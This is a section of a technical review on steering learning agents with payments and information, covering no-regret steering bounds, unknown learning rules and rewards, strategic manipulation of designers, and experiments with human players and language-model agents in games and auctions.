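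The table compares the guarantees for agents whose regret grows as √T, ignoring logarithmic factors:

| Target | Designer sees | Average payment | Distance from target | Largest payment | Rounds needed to halve the payment bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, one-shot game | Actions | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/4) | Constant | 16 times as many |
| Fixed, sequential game | Full strategies | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/4) | Constant | 16 times as many |
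| Fixed, sequential game | Moves | T^(−1/8) | T^(−1/4) | Grows as T^(1/8) | 256 times as many |
| Computed during steering, sequential game | Full strategies | T^(−1/6) | T^(−1/6) | Constant | 64 times as many |
| Computed during steering, sequential game (Yorulmaz and Başar) | Moves | T^(−1/8) | T^(−1/4) | Grows as T^(1/8) | 256 times as many |

*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) extends no-regret steering to large populations in an environment the designer doesn't know.

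### Tests in benchmark games

The March 2026 version of *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* tests TrajectorySteer in four games: three-player Kuhn poker, a small version of Battleship, a ridesharing game in which two drivers compete for passengers, and Sheriff, in which a smuggler can bribe the official who decides whether to inspect the cargo. The designer computes the best equilibrium in advance. The agents learn with CFR+, a standard algorithm for sequential games, and receive no payments in the first ten rounds.

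In all four games and for every type of equilibrium tested, the payments steered the agents towards the designer's optimum. In most cases, a constant P of 8 or less was enough to bring them to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds. Larger values of P sped up convergence but increased the payments.

The theorem's settings for α and P were too extreme to use. The experiments instead kept P constant and adjusted α to the agents' current distance from the target, so the theorem does not cover these runs. The results suggest that steering can cost much less than the worst-case bounds imply, but they come from small games and a single learning algorithm.

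### Combining payments with information

A designer that knows something the agents don't can also influence them by choosing what to reveal. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) studies two agents that each decide whether to invest. An agent that invests alone earns a positive amount z. If both invest, each earns z + y, where y is positive in a good state of the world and negative in a bad one. An agent that doesn't invest earns nothing. The designer sees the state, sends both agents a public signal about it, and wants both to invest every time.

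Suppose z = 0.2, y is 0.2 in the good state and −1 in the bad state, and the two states are equally likely. If both agents always invest, each earns 0.4 in the good state and −0.8 in the bad state, an average of −0.2. No signal can change this average, because signals don't affect how often the bad state occurs. Each agent would do better by never investing, so information alone cannot achieve the target.

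Vanishing payments don't help either. The designer could promise money to an agent that invests alone, which would cost nothing once both invested. But each agent would then still be losing 0.2 per round and would have a reason to stop. The designer has to pay each agent at least 0.2 per round on average for as long as it wants both to invest.

Yorulmaz and colleagues summarise which targets a designer can always reach, combining their own results with earlier ones:

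| Target | Information or recommendations alone | Vanishing payments alone | Both together | Constant payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent's part is strictly dominant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pure Nash equilibrium, no hidden information | Not applicable | Yes | Not applicable | Yes |
| Bayes-correlated equilibrium | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Any outcome the designer chooses | No | No | No | Yes |

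The paper's own scheme pays a constant amount M for investing, whatever the state. To make investing worthwhile even in the bad state, M has to exceed −(z + y), which is 0.8 in the example. (The paper prints this condition with the wrong sign.) If the signal reveals nothing, the agents respond to the average over both states, and any M above 0.2 is enough. An informative signal can therefore make steering more expensive, because agents that know the state is bad need a larger payment. The designer has to keep paying, but in return the agents' incentive to comply doesn't shrink over time, so the share of rounds with deviations falls as T^(−1/2).

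When payments cannot shrink to zero, the designer must decide whether the target is worth paying for. Zhang and colleagues define a correlated equilibrium with payments, in which the designer chooses recommendations and payments together and no agent gains by disobeying. The equilibrium that maximizes the designer's payoff after payments gives the highest long-run average payoff that a designer can guarantee against every no-regret learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation costs the designer 4 per round, so it is worth paying for only if the designer gains more than 4 per round when both agents cooperate instead of defecting.

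Yorulmaz and colleagues also use information to give the agents a better starting point. Before the repeated game begins, the designer announces how its signals will depend on the state. The agents work out their best joint response and start learning from it rather than from random choices. This tightens the bound on deviations by a constant factor but doesn't change the T^(−1/2) rate. With two actions and 95% confidence, the leading constant for each signal falls from about 7.2 to as low as 3.8 if the agents start out almost certain to invest.

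In two sets of simulations with 50 runs each, agents with this head start deviated less than agents that started at random. But the simulations don't test whether the constant payments were necessary, because with the chosen rewards and probability of a good state, investing was already the better choice on average without them. The initial stage also requires the agents to understand the signals and coordinate on a joint response before the first round, which is a much stronger assumption than that they avoid regret.

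## What if the designer does not know the agents' rewards or learning rules?

No-regret steering works for many learning rules, but its bounds have to cover the worst case among them, and the designer usually has to know the game. A designer may not know how the agents learn, what rewards they care about, or how their actions change the environment. An agent that knows the designer is studying it may also exploit this ignorance by acting as if it wanted something else.

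### One run to identify a learning rule

Huang and colleagues study a designer that knows the game and the agents' rewards but not how the agents learn. They assume Markovian agents, whose next policies depend only on their current policies and the current rewards:

πₜ₊₁ ~ f( · | πₜ, R + uₜ ).

Here R is the list of intrinsic rewards, uₜ is the non-negative reward modification at step t, and f is the learning rule, which may be random. Many policy-gradient methods satisfy this assumption, but an agent that stores past reward modifications does not. The assumption also has some support as a model of people, who tend to rely too heavily on recent experience.

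The designer gets a single run of T steps, because it cannot reset real agents and start again. It does have a finite list F of candidate rules that includes the true one, and it can simulate each candidate as often as it likes. Before the run, it looks for a steering strategy that maximises

(1/|F|) Σ_f E[ β × goal(π_T₊₁) − Σₜ cost(πₜ, uₜ) ],

where the first sum runs over the candidate rules. The goal function scores the final policies, the cost is what the agents collect, and β weighs one against the other. The strategy can base each payment on everything that has happened so far, since the agents' past reactions are the only evidence about which rule they follow.

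The solution is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other strategy does at least as well on both outcome and cost under every candidate rule and better under at least one. But a strategy can do well on average and still fail against one rule on a long list. Huang and colleagues can guarantee good final policies under every rule only if β grows in proportion to the length of the list and some strategy exists whose worst error is smaller by the same factor.

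They also prove when steering is possible. Natural policy gradient multiplies each action's probability by an exponential function of its advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the agent's current average. If the agents learn this way and every action starts with positive probability, the designer can bring them as close as it likes to its goal with enough steps and large enough payments. The proof uses payments that make each action's advantage proportional to log(π*(a)/πₜ(a)), where π* is the target policy and πₜ is the current one. For example, if a Stag Hunt agent hunts 10% of the time, the target is 90%, and each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap in log-odds, the agent hunts 66% of the time after 10 steps and 84% after 20.

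The target doesn't have to be an equilibrium, because only the policies at the end of the run count. If it isn't an equilibrium, the agents can move away from it once the payments stop, as they did in the prisoner's dilemma studied by Baumann and colleagues.

A designer who does not know the agents' learning rule can still succeed if they can identify it early in the run and then steer the agents from whatever policies they have reached. Identification is quick if, whatever the agents' current policies, there is some payment for which the candidate rules predict clearly different next steps. The number of steps needed then grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate rules.

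### Few candidates and many candidates

If the list of possible learning rules is short, the designer can keep a probability for each rule, update it by Bayes' rule after every step, and base the payments on these probabilities as well as on the agents' policies. Huang and colleagues tested this in the Stag Hunt with agents whose learning rate varied randomly around an average of either 0.7 or 1.0. They defined success as finishing within 0.01 of the designer's goal.

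| Strategy | Success, average 0.7 | Cost | Success, average 1.0 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for 0.7 | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Designed for 1.0 | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Based on probabilities | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

A designer that wrongly assumes fast learners pays too little and usually fails, while one that wrongly assumes slow learners overpays by almost half. The probability-based strategy mostly avoids both errors, though it still failed 13% of the time with slow learners. Lack of data probably doesn't explain those failures. The learning rates had a standard deviation of 0.3, so picking the likelier candidate would be wrong 31% of the time after one observation but only 2% after 16, and the run had 500 steps.

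When there are many candidate learning rules, tracking a probability for each becomes impractical, so Huang and colleagues split the run in two. The designer first offers rewards chosen to reveal the agents' rule, then steers them as if the most likely candidate were correct.

Their test had ten agents, and the designer earned the most when all ten chose the same action. Some "greedy" agents learned more slowly when paid above a certain threshold, so the payments lasted longer. Each agent had one of three thresholds (one of them infinite), which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Below its threshold, a greedy agent behaves like any other, so the designer can't identify it with small payments. An exploration strategy trained to identify the agents' thresholds was almost always right after 30 steps, whereas random payments needed more than 300. The designer then did nearly as well as one that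 had known the thresholds from the start.

### Fitting the rule from a few observations

The method in *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes* (Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues, 2024) does not require a list of candidates with a simulator for each, which would be hard to supply. It fits a polynomial to the speed at which the agents' action probabilities change, sometimes from only four observations. Far too many polynomials fit four points, so the method also requires that the probabilities remain valid and that each agent moves, on balance, towards actions with higher rewards.

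The designer then applies model predictive control. It uses the fitted model to plan payments several steps ahead, penalising distance from the target, large payments and abrupt changes. It makes only the first payment in the plan, then observes the agents again and replans, which corrects some of the model's errors.

In one Stag Hunt, the agents initially hunted stag 40% and 30% of the time, well below the two-thirds at which doing so becomes worthwhile. After four observations, the designer steered both to hunt stag. Across 100 starting points, the final probabilities of hunting stag missed the target by 0.0002 on average. The average error was 0.66 when a small neural network supplied the model and 0.78 when a regression that ignored the constraints did.

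This test suits the method because the agents' true rule was itself a polynomial. In matching pennies, where the true rule was not a polynomial, the method's average error was 0.10, compared with 0.20 and 0.28 for the alternatives. All three models learned from 50 observations.

Canyakmaz and colleagues explore with small random payments. These cost little but would not reveal the greedy agents in the ten-agent test. But the random exploration that did so badly there was an adaptation of their approach, not their full method. Both teams assume that the designer knows the agents' rewards and, mostly, that it can see their policies. In a grid-world Stag Hunt, Huang and colleagues trained a steering strategy that used only the agents' recent behaviour, and the agents still learned to chase the stag, though the designer knew their learning rule.

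### Unknown rewards

Without the agents' rewards, the designer cannot write down the equilibrium conditions used to derive the hypergradient. With a single agent, the designer may not need them. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2025) estimates the designer's gradient from the agent's observed best responses, without recovering the agent's reward.

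With the smoothed lever, for example, the chance p of a pull changes with the payment at the rate p(1 − p)/τ, so the designer needs to know the temperature τ but not the agent's cost of effort. Suppose the designer pays 1.2 and sees an agent with temperature 0.1 pull 88% of the time. The chance of a pull then rises with the payment at a rate of 1.05, and the designer's payoff rises at a rate of about 1.05 × 8.8 − 0.88 = 8.4, so the designer should pay more. In a Markov decision process, a payment raises the value of an action by the discounted number of times the agent can expect to collect it afterwards, which the designer can estimate by watching the agent.

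Ma and colleagues proved that such a method converges, though only to a local optimum, and tested it on a small transition system and a gridworld. Their approach doesn't carry over directly to several agents. In the lake game, the effect of a subsidy depends on how much one agent's fishing hurts the other, which is part of the rewards the designer doesn't know. The designer can't learn this by watching the agents' current policies, and so has to experiment.

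*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang and colleagues) shows how a designer can learn the rewards of agents that are no-regret learners. Raising the payment for an action until the agent switches to it may not reveal the agent's rewards, because a no-regret learner responds to its whole history. If it has so far done better than any fixed action would have, it can behave arbitrarily for a long time before it has any regret.

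The designer instead plays against the agent, repeatedly moving money from the actions the agent favours to those it avoids, as if to minimise the agent's total reward. The game reaches equilibrium when the payments exactly cancel the agent's preferences, so the average payments reveal those preferences. For the lever, the average payment for pulling would exceed that for not pulling by 1. With several agents, the designer sends them signals that split the problem into a separate one for each agent.

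The designer can learn each agent's reward except for a part that doesn't depend on the agent's own action, and that part doesn't affect the equilibria. Learning the rest to within ε takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², and no method can improve on that rate. The least the designer has to pay is proportional to the number of rounds.

The original bound grows steeply with the size of the game. Yorulmaz and Başar reduce it. For two agents with two actions each, for example, the bound falls from 32,768/ε² to 32/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms. They also extend the method to sequential games.

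The designer can also steer the agents while it is still learning their preferences. In *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026), the designer alternates between payments that reveal those preferences and payments that work well if its current estimates are right.

### Unknown environments and large populations

A taxi firm may not know how long its drivers will take to travel between districts, or where they will end up if they follow the demand. With thousands of drivers, it also cannot study each one. A mean-field game simplifies the problem by treating the agents as interchangeable. Each agent's reward depends on its own state and action and on the population's distribution over states and actions, but not on what any particular other agent does.

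*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* covers a designer that knows neither the transitions nor the intrinsic rewards. After each round, the designer sees the population's distribution and the path of one randomly chosen agent, with noisy rewards. An agent's transitions depend only on its own state and action, not on the other agents. The agents must have low regret over every stretch of rounds, not just over the whole run, because the designer changes its target as it learns and an agent with low overall regret could still ignore some of the targets.

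The designer can steer the population to a chosen policy without knowing where any action leads. In each state, it compares how many agents take each action with how many would under the target policy, and pays more for actions that too few agents take. Suppose all the drivers are at the station, and the target sends half of them north and half south. If 80% go north, the designer pays 0.6 for going south and nothing for going north. The designer pays nothing for either direction once the split is even.

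Choosing the target is harder, because the designer doesn't know which distributions the population can reach. It keeps a set of transition models that are consistent with the data, picks the model and policy with the highest predicted payoff, and steers the agents to that policy. Either the designer gets the predicted payoff, or the agents' paths show where the model was wrong. This approach is called optimism. To give the agents time to adapt, the designer reconsiders its target only when the number of observations of some state and action at some time step has doubled. With 10 time steps, 10 states and 5 actions, it changes the target at most about 10,000 times in a million rounds.

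When the agents have no intrinsic rewards and their regret grows as √T, the designer's average payment and its average shortfall from the best payoff both fall as T^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors.

Agents' unknown intrinsic rewards can lead them away from the target, so the designer tries to cancel these rewards. If the highest possible reward is 1 and an action is worth 0.7 to an agent, the designer adds 0.3 to bring the total to 1. Doing this for every action makes them all equally attractive. If the designer knows only that the reward lies between 0.6 and 0.8, it uses a pessimistic estimate of at most 0.6 and so adds at least 0.4. Errors in the estimate can then only make a poorly understood action too attractive, and when agents try that action, the designer gets the data it lacks.

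For common classes of reward functions, the shortfall still shrinks as T^(−1/4), and so does the average payment above a baseline. The baseline is the cost of cancelling the true rewards exactly. It can be large, and in the example it is 0.3 at every step. If the target were already an equilibrium, the designer might not need to cancel anything, so this guarantee gives little information about the smallest payments that would work. The paper leaves the search for smaller payments to future work.

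### Agents with the wrong model

Sometimes the designer understands the environment and the agent doesn't. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies a designer that pays a single agent according to how the state changes. For each action it might want the agent to take, the designer finds the contract that makes the agent prefer that action at the lowest expected payment. The agent judges the contract by its own transition probabilities, which may be wrong, while the designer calculates the expected payment from the true ones. When the models are known, the designer can solve a linear program at each step, working backwards from the last.

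The mismatch can make incentives cheaper. Suppose effort costs the agent 1 and produces a breakthrough 1% of the time, but the agent believes the figure is 5%. If the designer offers a prize of 20 for a breakthrough, the agent expects to earn 1 on average, enough to cover its effort, so it accepts. The designer actually pays 0.2 on average, and the agent loses 0.8. Yılmaz and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with random models. The designer promised more money than when both sides shared the true model, but paid out less and ended up better off, while the agent overestimated its own returns.

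To use such contracts, the designer has to know what the agent believes. It can learn about these beliefs from the agent's choices, but not from how the state changes, which depends on the true probabilities. The designer starts with a list of possible agent models and updates their probabilities after each episode. It then draws one model at random according to those probabilities and offers the contract that would be best if that model were correct.

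With 300 candidate models and three decisions per episode, the designer's beliefs converged to the agent's true model. With one decision per episode, they sometimes didn't, because the agent rarely or never visited some states. If the list left out the true model, the designer lost less when the candidates were close to it, but small differences between models could still change the designer's payoff noticeably. The method has no theoretical guarantee yet. The simulated agent kept its wrong model through 200 episodes, whereas a real agent might notice that the prizes rarely came.

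### Agents that mislead the designer

All these methods assume that an agent's behaviour honestly reflects its rewards. Suppose the designer of the lever game doesn't know that pulling costs the agent 1, and raises the payment until the agent pulls. An agent that realises this can refuse every offer below 5. It forgoes a small profit during the experiment and then collects 5 a round. Bounded regret limits how long an agent can keep refusing, since every profitable offer it refuses adds to its regret. But an agent that cares about its total payoff may accept that regret in exchange for higher payments later.

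The same kind of deception can occur in games where the leader chooses a strategy and makes no payments. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019), the follower consistently acts as if it had different preferences, and the leader responds to the preferences it infers. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) proves that the follower can always compute the best preferences to fake, and can do so in polynomial time. If the follower accepts an arbitrarily small loss, it can also choose fake preferences for which the leader's problem has only one solution, so it needn't rely on how the leader breaks ties.

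The damage depends on how far the agent will depart from its best response. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) analyzes this in a repeated game with one follower and quadratic costs. The designer announces how it will react to the follower's action and to its own estimate of the follower's type. If the estimate is correct, the follower's best response gives the designer its best possible result. But the follower would prefer a different estimate, which for one set of costs is three times its true type. To shift the estimate, the follower has to deviate from its best response, and each deviation raises its cost in proportion to the square of the deviation.

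Let C be the follower's budget for these costs over T rounds. The designer's worst-case regret, compared with knowing the type, is of the order of

max{ log T, min{C, T} }.

Without manipulation, only the ordinary statistical error remains, and regret per round approaches zero. If the manipulation budget is a fixed amount per round, the designer's loss per round does not approach zero, whatever learning rule the designer uses.

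The proof of the lower bound assumes, for contradiction, that a learning rule is accurate for two similar types. A follower of one type could imitate the other by adding a constant to its actions, and the designer would see exactly the data that the other type would produce. If the follower prefers the resulting estimate, it benefits from imitating, so the rule cannot be accurate for both types.

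The designer can achieve the best possible order of regret by correcting its past observations for the known effect of its own estimates and then averaging them. It doesn't need to know the follower's budget.

Manipulation can help a designer that uses a poor rule. In an example from Güçlü and colleagues, a designer that relies only on the latest observation has an average estimate of 46% of the true value. A follower that wants a higher estimate raises it to 48%, which lowers the designer's regret by about 0.3%. But when the budget is about 30 times as large, regret is about 6% higher than without manipulation.

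### Delays and safety margins

If the agent is less patient than the designer, the designer can protect itself by waiting before it acts on what it has learned. Suppose refusing an offer for the lever could raise the payment by 4 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.9, this increase is worth 40 to the agent when the higher payments begin. If the designer waits 100 rounds before using the observation, the increase is worth only 0.001 at the time of the refusal. The agent will then refuse an offer only if accepting would gain it less than 0.001, so the designer learns the cost of effort almost exactly.

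Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, build on this idea for an agent that reports a private type in each round, takes hidden actions and knows the designer's algorithm. The designer sees only the reports and its own rewards. The delay makes the agent behave almost as if it cared only about the current round, but the designer's estimates of the agent's rewards still contain small errors, so it adds a safety margin to the agent's incentives based on how uncertain the estimates are. For the lever, this would mean paying slightly more than the estimated cost of effort. Among the policies that keep this margin, the designer tries those that might earn it the most. Its regret grows roughly as √T, even though it doesn't know the agent's discount factor.

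This result is consistent with the lower bound of Güçlü and colleagues, because their follower values all rounds equally and so loses nothing by waiting. Their bound also covers learning rules with delays. A delay is therefore a good defence against an impatient customer but a poor one against a large firm that expects to deal with the same regulator for decades.

Margins can also help when there are several agents. In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025), the designer asks agents for reports and sets rewards that make honesty worthwhile under every set of beliefs that its data haven't ruled out. As its estimates improve, it needs a smaller margin and can keep agents honest with smaller rewards. A matching lower bound shows that no mechanism of this kind can do better in the worst case.

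## Do people and language-model agents respond as the models assume?

Even an agent that deceives the designer understands what it can gain from the rewards. But people may misread a reward or care about something else, and a language model may never have been trained on the reward.

### Training rewards and stated payoffs

If a payment is part of the reward used in training, the learning algorithm makes actions that earned more reward more likely, even if the agent has no information about the payment. When a prompt only describes a payoff to a language model, the model's parameters stay fixed, so the payoff affects its choice only if the model takes it into account when it answers.

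In the Stag Hunt, an agent in training learns from the promise of 3 to a lone hunter only by sometimes hunting alone and collecting the money. A language model could respond to the promise before anyone had hunted. But it could also ignore the promise in every round, and no training update would correct this.

In the AI Economist, Zheng and colleagues train simulated workers to maximise income after tax and also show them the current tax rates. If the rates changed after training, the workers could respond only as far as they had learned to use the rates they were shown.

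Most experiments in the earlier sections trained agents on the modified reward, as Agarwal and colleagues did with language models. Karten and colleagues instead told their language-model workers about taxes in a prompt. The workers still adjusted to new rates, so describing an incentive to agents can also change their behavior.

People often read the rules as well, but they also learn from what they earn.

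### Human taxpayers

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues tested one of the AI Economist's tax schedules on US participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Groups of four spent five minutes gathering materials and building houses in a simplified version of the simulation. They couldn't trade, because the researchers couldn't find a trading interface that was easy enough to use. Players received $5 plus a bonus that depended on their income and labour, and they averaged $11.26 for about half an hour.

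The players faced four tax systems in random order: no taxes, the 2018 US federal rates, the Saez tax and a fixed schedule that the AI Economist's planner had found. This last schedule taxed incomes between 39 and 160 coins more heavily than the others did. Because it was fixed, the trial did not test a planner that sets new taxes each year.

People produced less than the simulated agents, so the researchers divided the income thresholds by three so that players' incomes would reach every tax bracket. Some players blocked others' access to wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the simulated agents had not learned to do. Zheng and colleagues think the lack of trading was partly responsible.

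On equality times productivity, the AI schedule did significantly better than no taxes and about as well as the Saez tax. The paper reports that the AI schedule also beat the US rates, but gives statistical significance only for the comparison with no taxes. In a separate batch of 60 episodes, the AI schedule did significantly better than all three alternatives on average utility weighted towards poorer players. The planner was trained to maximise equality times productivity, so its clearest success with people was on a different objective.

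The result for equality times productivity is also weaker than it looks. The test treated each player as a separate observation, although all four players in an episode share the same score. The researchers dropped 14 of the 125 episodes because total output was below 1,000 coins. Connection problems and inactive players explain some of the low output, but taxes also affect output, so dropping these episodes could bias the comparison.

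### A redistribution rule that players voted for

The planner in the AI Economist trained on agents that maximise their own reward. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) instead trained a designer on agents that imitate people.

In the game, four players decide in each of ten rounds how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players. One player has 10 coins per round, and the other three have the same number as each other, between 2 and 10.

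If the rule splits the fund equally, a player who contributes a coin gets back only 0.4, so each player does best by contributing nothing. If players get back 1.6 for each coin they put in, everyone gains by contributing, but the rich player gains most. A third rule, liberal egalitarian, pays players according to the share of their own coins that they contribute. If the players have 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins and contribute everything, the fund grows to 25.6 and each player gets 6.4, which is less than the 10 coins the rich player could have kept. But if the rich player contributes nothing, the others get only 3.2 each.

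Koster and colleagues trained neural networks on about 4,000 sets of data from pilot games to imitate players. The designer then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that would win the most votes from these virtual players. The resulting rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one but pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins.

New groups of people then played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted on which to play again for money.

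| Rival | How the rival divides the fund | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66.2% of 776 |
| Libertarian | By coins contributed | 60.8% of 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian | By share of own coins contributed | 54.5% of 1,744 |
| Rule trained on rational agents | Mostly to the poorer players, if endowments differ | 57.2% of 736 |
| Human referees | As each referee sees fit | 62.4% of 244 |

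The referees were 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. The learned rule had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian one when endowments were most unequal.

The comparison with the rule trained on rational agents tests the assumption behind most reward design. The researchers used the same learning method for both rules, but trained this one on agents that maximised their own earnings instead of on imitations of people. When endowments were unequal, it favoured the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which hurt everyone, including the poorer players. When all four players had 10 coins, people liked the two rules about equally. Self-interested agents were therefore an adequate substitute for people in the equal game but not in the unequal ones.

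Another experiment gave more support to simple models of learning. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained a rule for a similar game without human data. Their simulated players adjusted their contributions by gradient ascent on their own earnings, and the designer differentiated through ten such steps. With 236 groups of people, the rule led to higher average earnings than four simpler ones. Many players dropped out, however, and the software made random choices in their place. The researchers excluded these choices, 39% of all responses, from the analysis, but the remaining players had still been reacting to them.

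### A resource that can run out

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, tested a harder problem, in which a bad rule can destroy the resource. A pool starts with 200 units. In each round, a manager hands out some of it to four players, who keep as much as they like and return the rest. The returned amount grows by 40%, but the pool can't exceed 200 units, and the game ends once it is empty.

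The manager again trained on imitations of people. The researchers then compared it with three fixed rules, using 40 new groups of people for each:

| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% |
| Average of equal and proportional shares | 30% | 30% |
| Shares proportional to the last amount returned | 60% | 0% |
| Learned manager | 65% | 55% |

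(The paper gives the last figure as 55% of the surviving games, but there were 26 of these and no whole number of them gives 55%, whereas 22 of all 40 games does.)

Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing received nothing from then on and so could never rejoin. The learned manager typically withheld resources from such players for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. Players kept about 150% more in total under the learned manager than under the proportional rule, and the amounts were more equal.

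The virtual players predicted these results closely, and also predicted how people would respond to a rule that was not in their training data. This rule mixes equal and proportional shares, giving equal shares a weight of (R/200)²² when the pool holds R units. The weight is 1 when the pool is full, but falls to 0.32 at 190 units and 0.10 at 180. People did about as well under this rule as under the learned manager.

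The researchers then trained a new manager on the additional data. In a test with 80 groups for each rule, players kept more under the new manager than under the simple rule, but they thought the simple rule was fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play with it again. The designer had maximised the players' total earnings, but the players also cared about other things.

People's response also changed with experience. When groups played three games in a row, the amount they kept rose from the first game to the third under the new manager and fell under the proportional rule.

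Models that imitate people are least reliable when a reward change moves the whole group to a new equilibrium. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telephones, whose adoption jumps once enough people have one. A model trained on data from before the jump would not predict it. A model of people's underlying preferences might, but those preferences are hard to estimate from behaviour at a single equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, for example, if players always gather, their behaviour doesn't show how sure they would need to be that a partner will hunt before they would hunt too.

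### Personas and payoffs

Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, tested whether language models follow payoffs stated in a prompt. In their game, an industrialist chooses whether to pollute, a government whether to regulate, an activist whether to campaign, and a citizen whether to buy green products. In 41 of the 53 scenarios, the four green choices form a Nash equilibrium and the four opposite choices do not. In the other 12, called tragedy scenarios, the opposite choices form a Nash equilibrium and the green ones do not.

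One model played all four roles, choosing for each without seeing the other roles' choices. The prompt either described each role's motives (a persona) or gave only the role's name and an instruction to act strategically. It also either listed every role's payoff for all 16 outcomes or gave a story from which the model had to infer the payoffs. The researchers ran each combination five times per scenario.

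With personas, all the models almost never reached the equilibrium in the tragedy scenarios, even when they could see the payoffs. The table shows how often they reached an equilibrium without personas:

| Model | Tragedy, payoffs hidden | Tragedy, payoffs visible | Green, payoffs hidden | Green, payoffs visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | About 0% | 65% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | About 0% | 90% | 96.1% | 16.6% |
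| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 98.0% | 50.2% |

Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that Qwen follows payoffs once the personas are gone and the payoffs are visible. The results from the tragedy scenarios fit this explanation, but those from the green scenarios don't. The payoffs in the green scenarios supported the green outcome, yet showing them to Qwen2.5-32B reduced its equilibrium rate from 96.1% to 16.6%. An agent that reliably followed payoffs would have done well in both kinds of scenario. The payoff table may have led the model to make more selfish-looking choices whether or not they increased its payoff. The table's 64 numbers may also have been too many for the model to process.

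The measure can also make individual behaviour look more extreme than it is. In a scenario with one equilibrium, the group reaches it only if all four roles make the right choice. If each role did so independently 64% of the time, the group would reach the equilibrium in about 17% of runs. In a tragedy scenario, an activist that always campaigned could keep the rate at 0% even if the industrialist always pursued profits. The results therefore show that personas change the group's outcome, but not that every role ignored its payoffs.

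The exact wording also affected the results. Across seven versions of the personas with the same payoffs, the average scenario produced more than two different outcomes. All four models are small and much weaker than the strongest models of 2026, and each game lasted only one round.

A designer who offers payments to language models in a prompt therefore needs to test those payments with the personas and wording that the agents will have. The language of the prompt may also matter. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in English and Vietnamese, with all payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. They report that cooperation depended on both the incentives and the language.

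Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change the best responses, but it can change the behaviour of an agent whose choice probabilities shift gradually as payoffs change. For an agent with temperature τ, multiplying payoffs by 10 has the same effect as dividing τ by 10. But payoffs can't explain a difference between languages. The cooperation rates are hard to interpret because the paper describes option A as defection, while its payoff table makes A the cooperative choice.

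### The same auction in different words

Presentation can change behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, studied this in second-price auctions, where bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the others do. Three bidders competed for an item worth between $0 and $49 to each. The language models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, which the researchers chose because they still made mistakes.

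All four models bid too little on average. They wrote a short plan before each bid, and the most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit. That strategy makes sense when winners pay their own bid, but in this auction they pay the second-highest bid.

These errors shrank in an ascending auction with equivalent rules, where the price rises step by step and bidders decide only whether to stay in. GPT-4o's average bid went from $3.30 below the true value to $0.50 below, and Gemma's from $5.30 below to $0.30 below.

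Zhu and colleagues also kept the sealed bids and added text to the prompt. They measured the average size of the bidding error and counted how often the plans used language related to the added text:

| Added text | Plans with related language | Average error | Evidence that bids changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | 0% → 0% | $3.20 → $1.95 | p = 0.015, q = 0.068 |
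| The possible outcomes of a bid, laid out as paths | 33.0% → 32.7% | $3.20 → $1.29 | p = 0.017, q = 0.068 |
| Consider the worst case for each bid | 2.0% → 43.0% | $3.24 → $3.07 | p = 0.81 |
| Consider what the others will do | 27.8% → 42.7% | $3.16 → $3.93 | q = 0.027 |
| A risk-averse persona | 29.0% → 99.3% | $3.20 → $4.71 | q = 0.027 |

Each p-value applies to a single comparison. The q-values correct for testing 20 interventions, some of which could appear to work by chance. The two improvements were among four comparisons the researchers had designated as primary. Both are significant before the correction but narrowly miss the usual threshold of 0.05 after it, while the two harmful changes still meet it. None of these four effects was significant in a check that treated each model as a single observation, but with only four models, that check has little power.

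When a plan named an amount, the bid almost always matched it, so the plans were not meaningless. But the two texts that improved bids did not make the related language more common in the plans, and the worst-case text changed the plans without detectably improving bids. A designer who judged the texts by the models' explanations could have picked the wrong one. However, counting keywords is a crude measure of understanding, and it can't show how the models reached their decisions.

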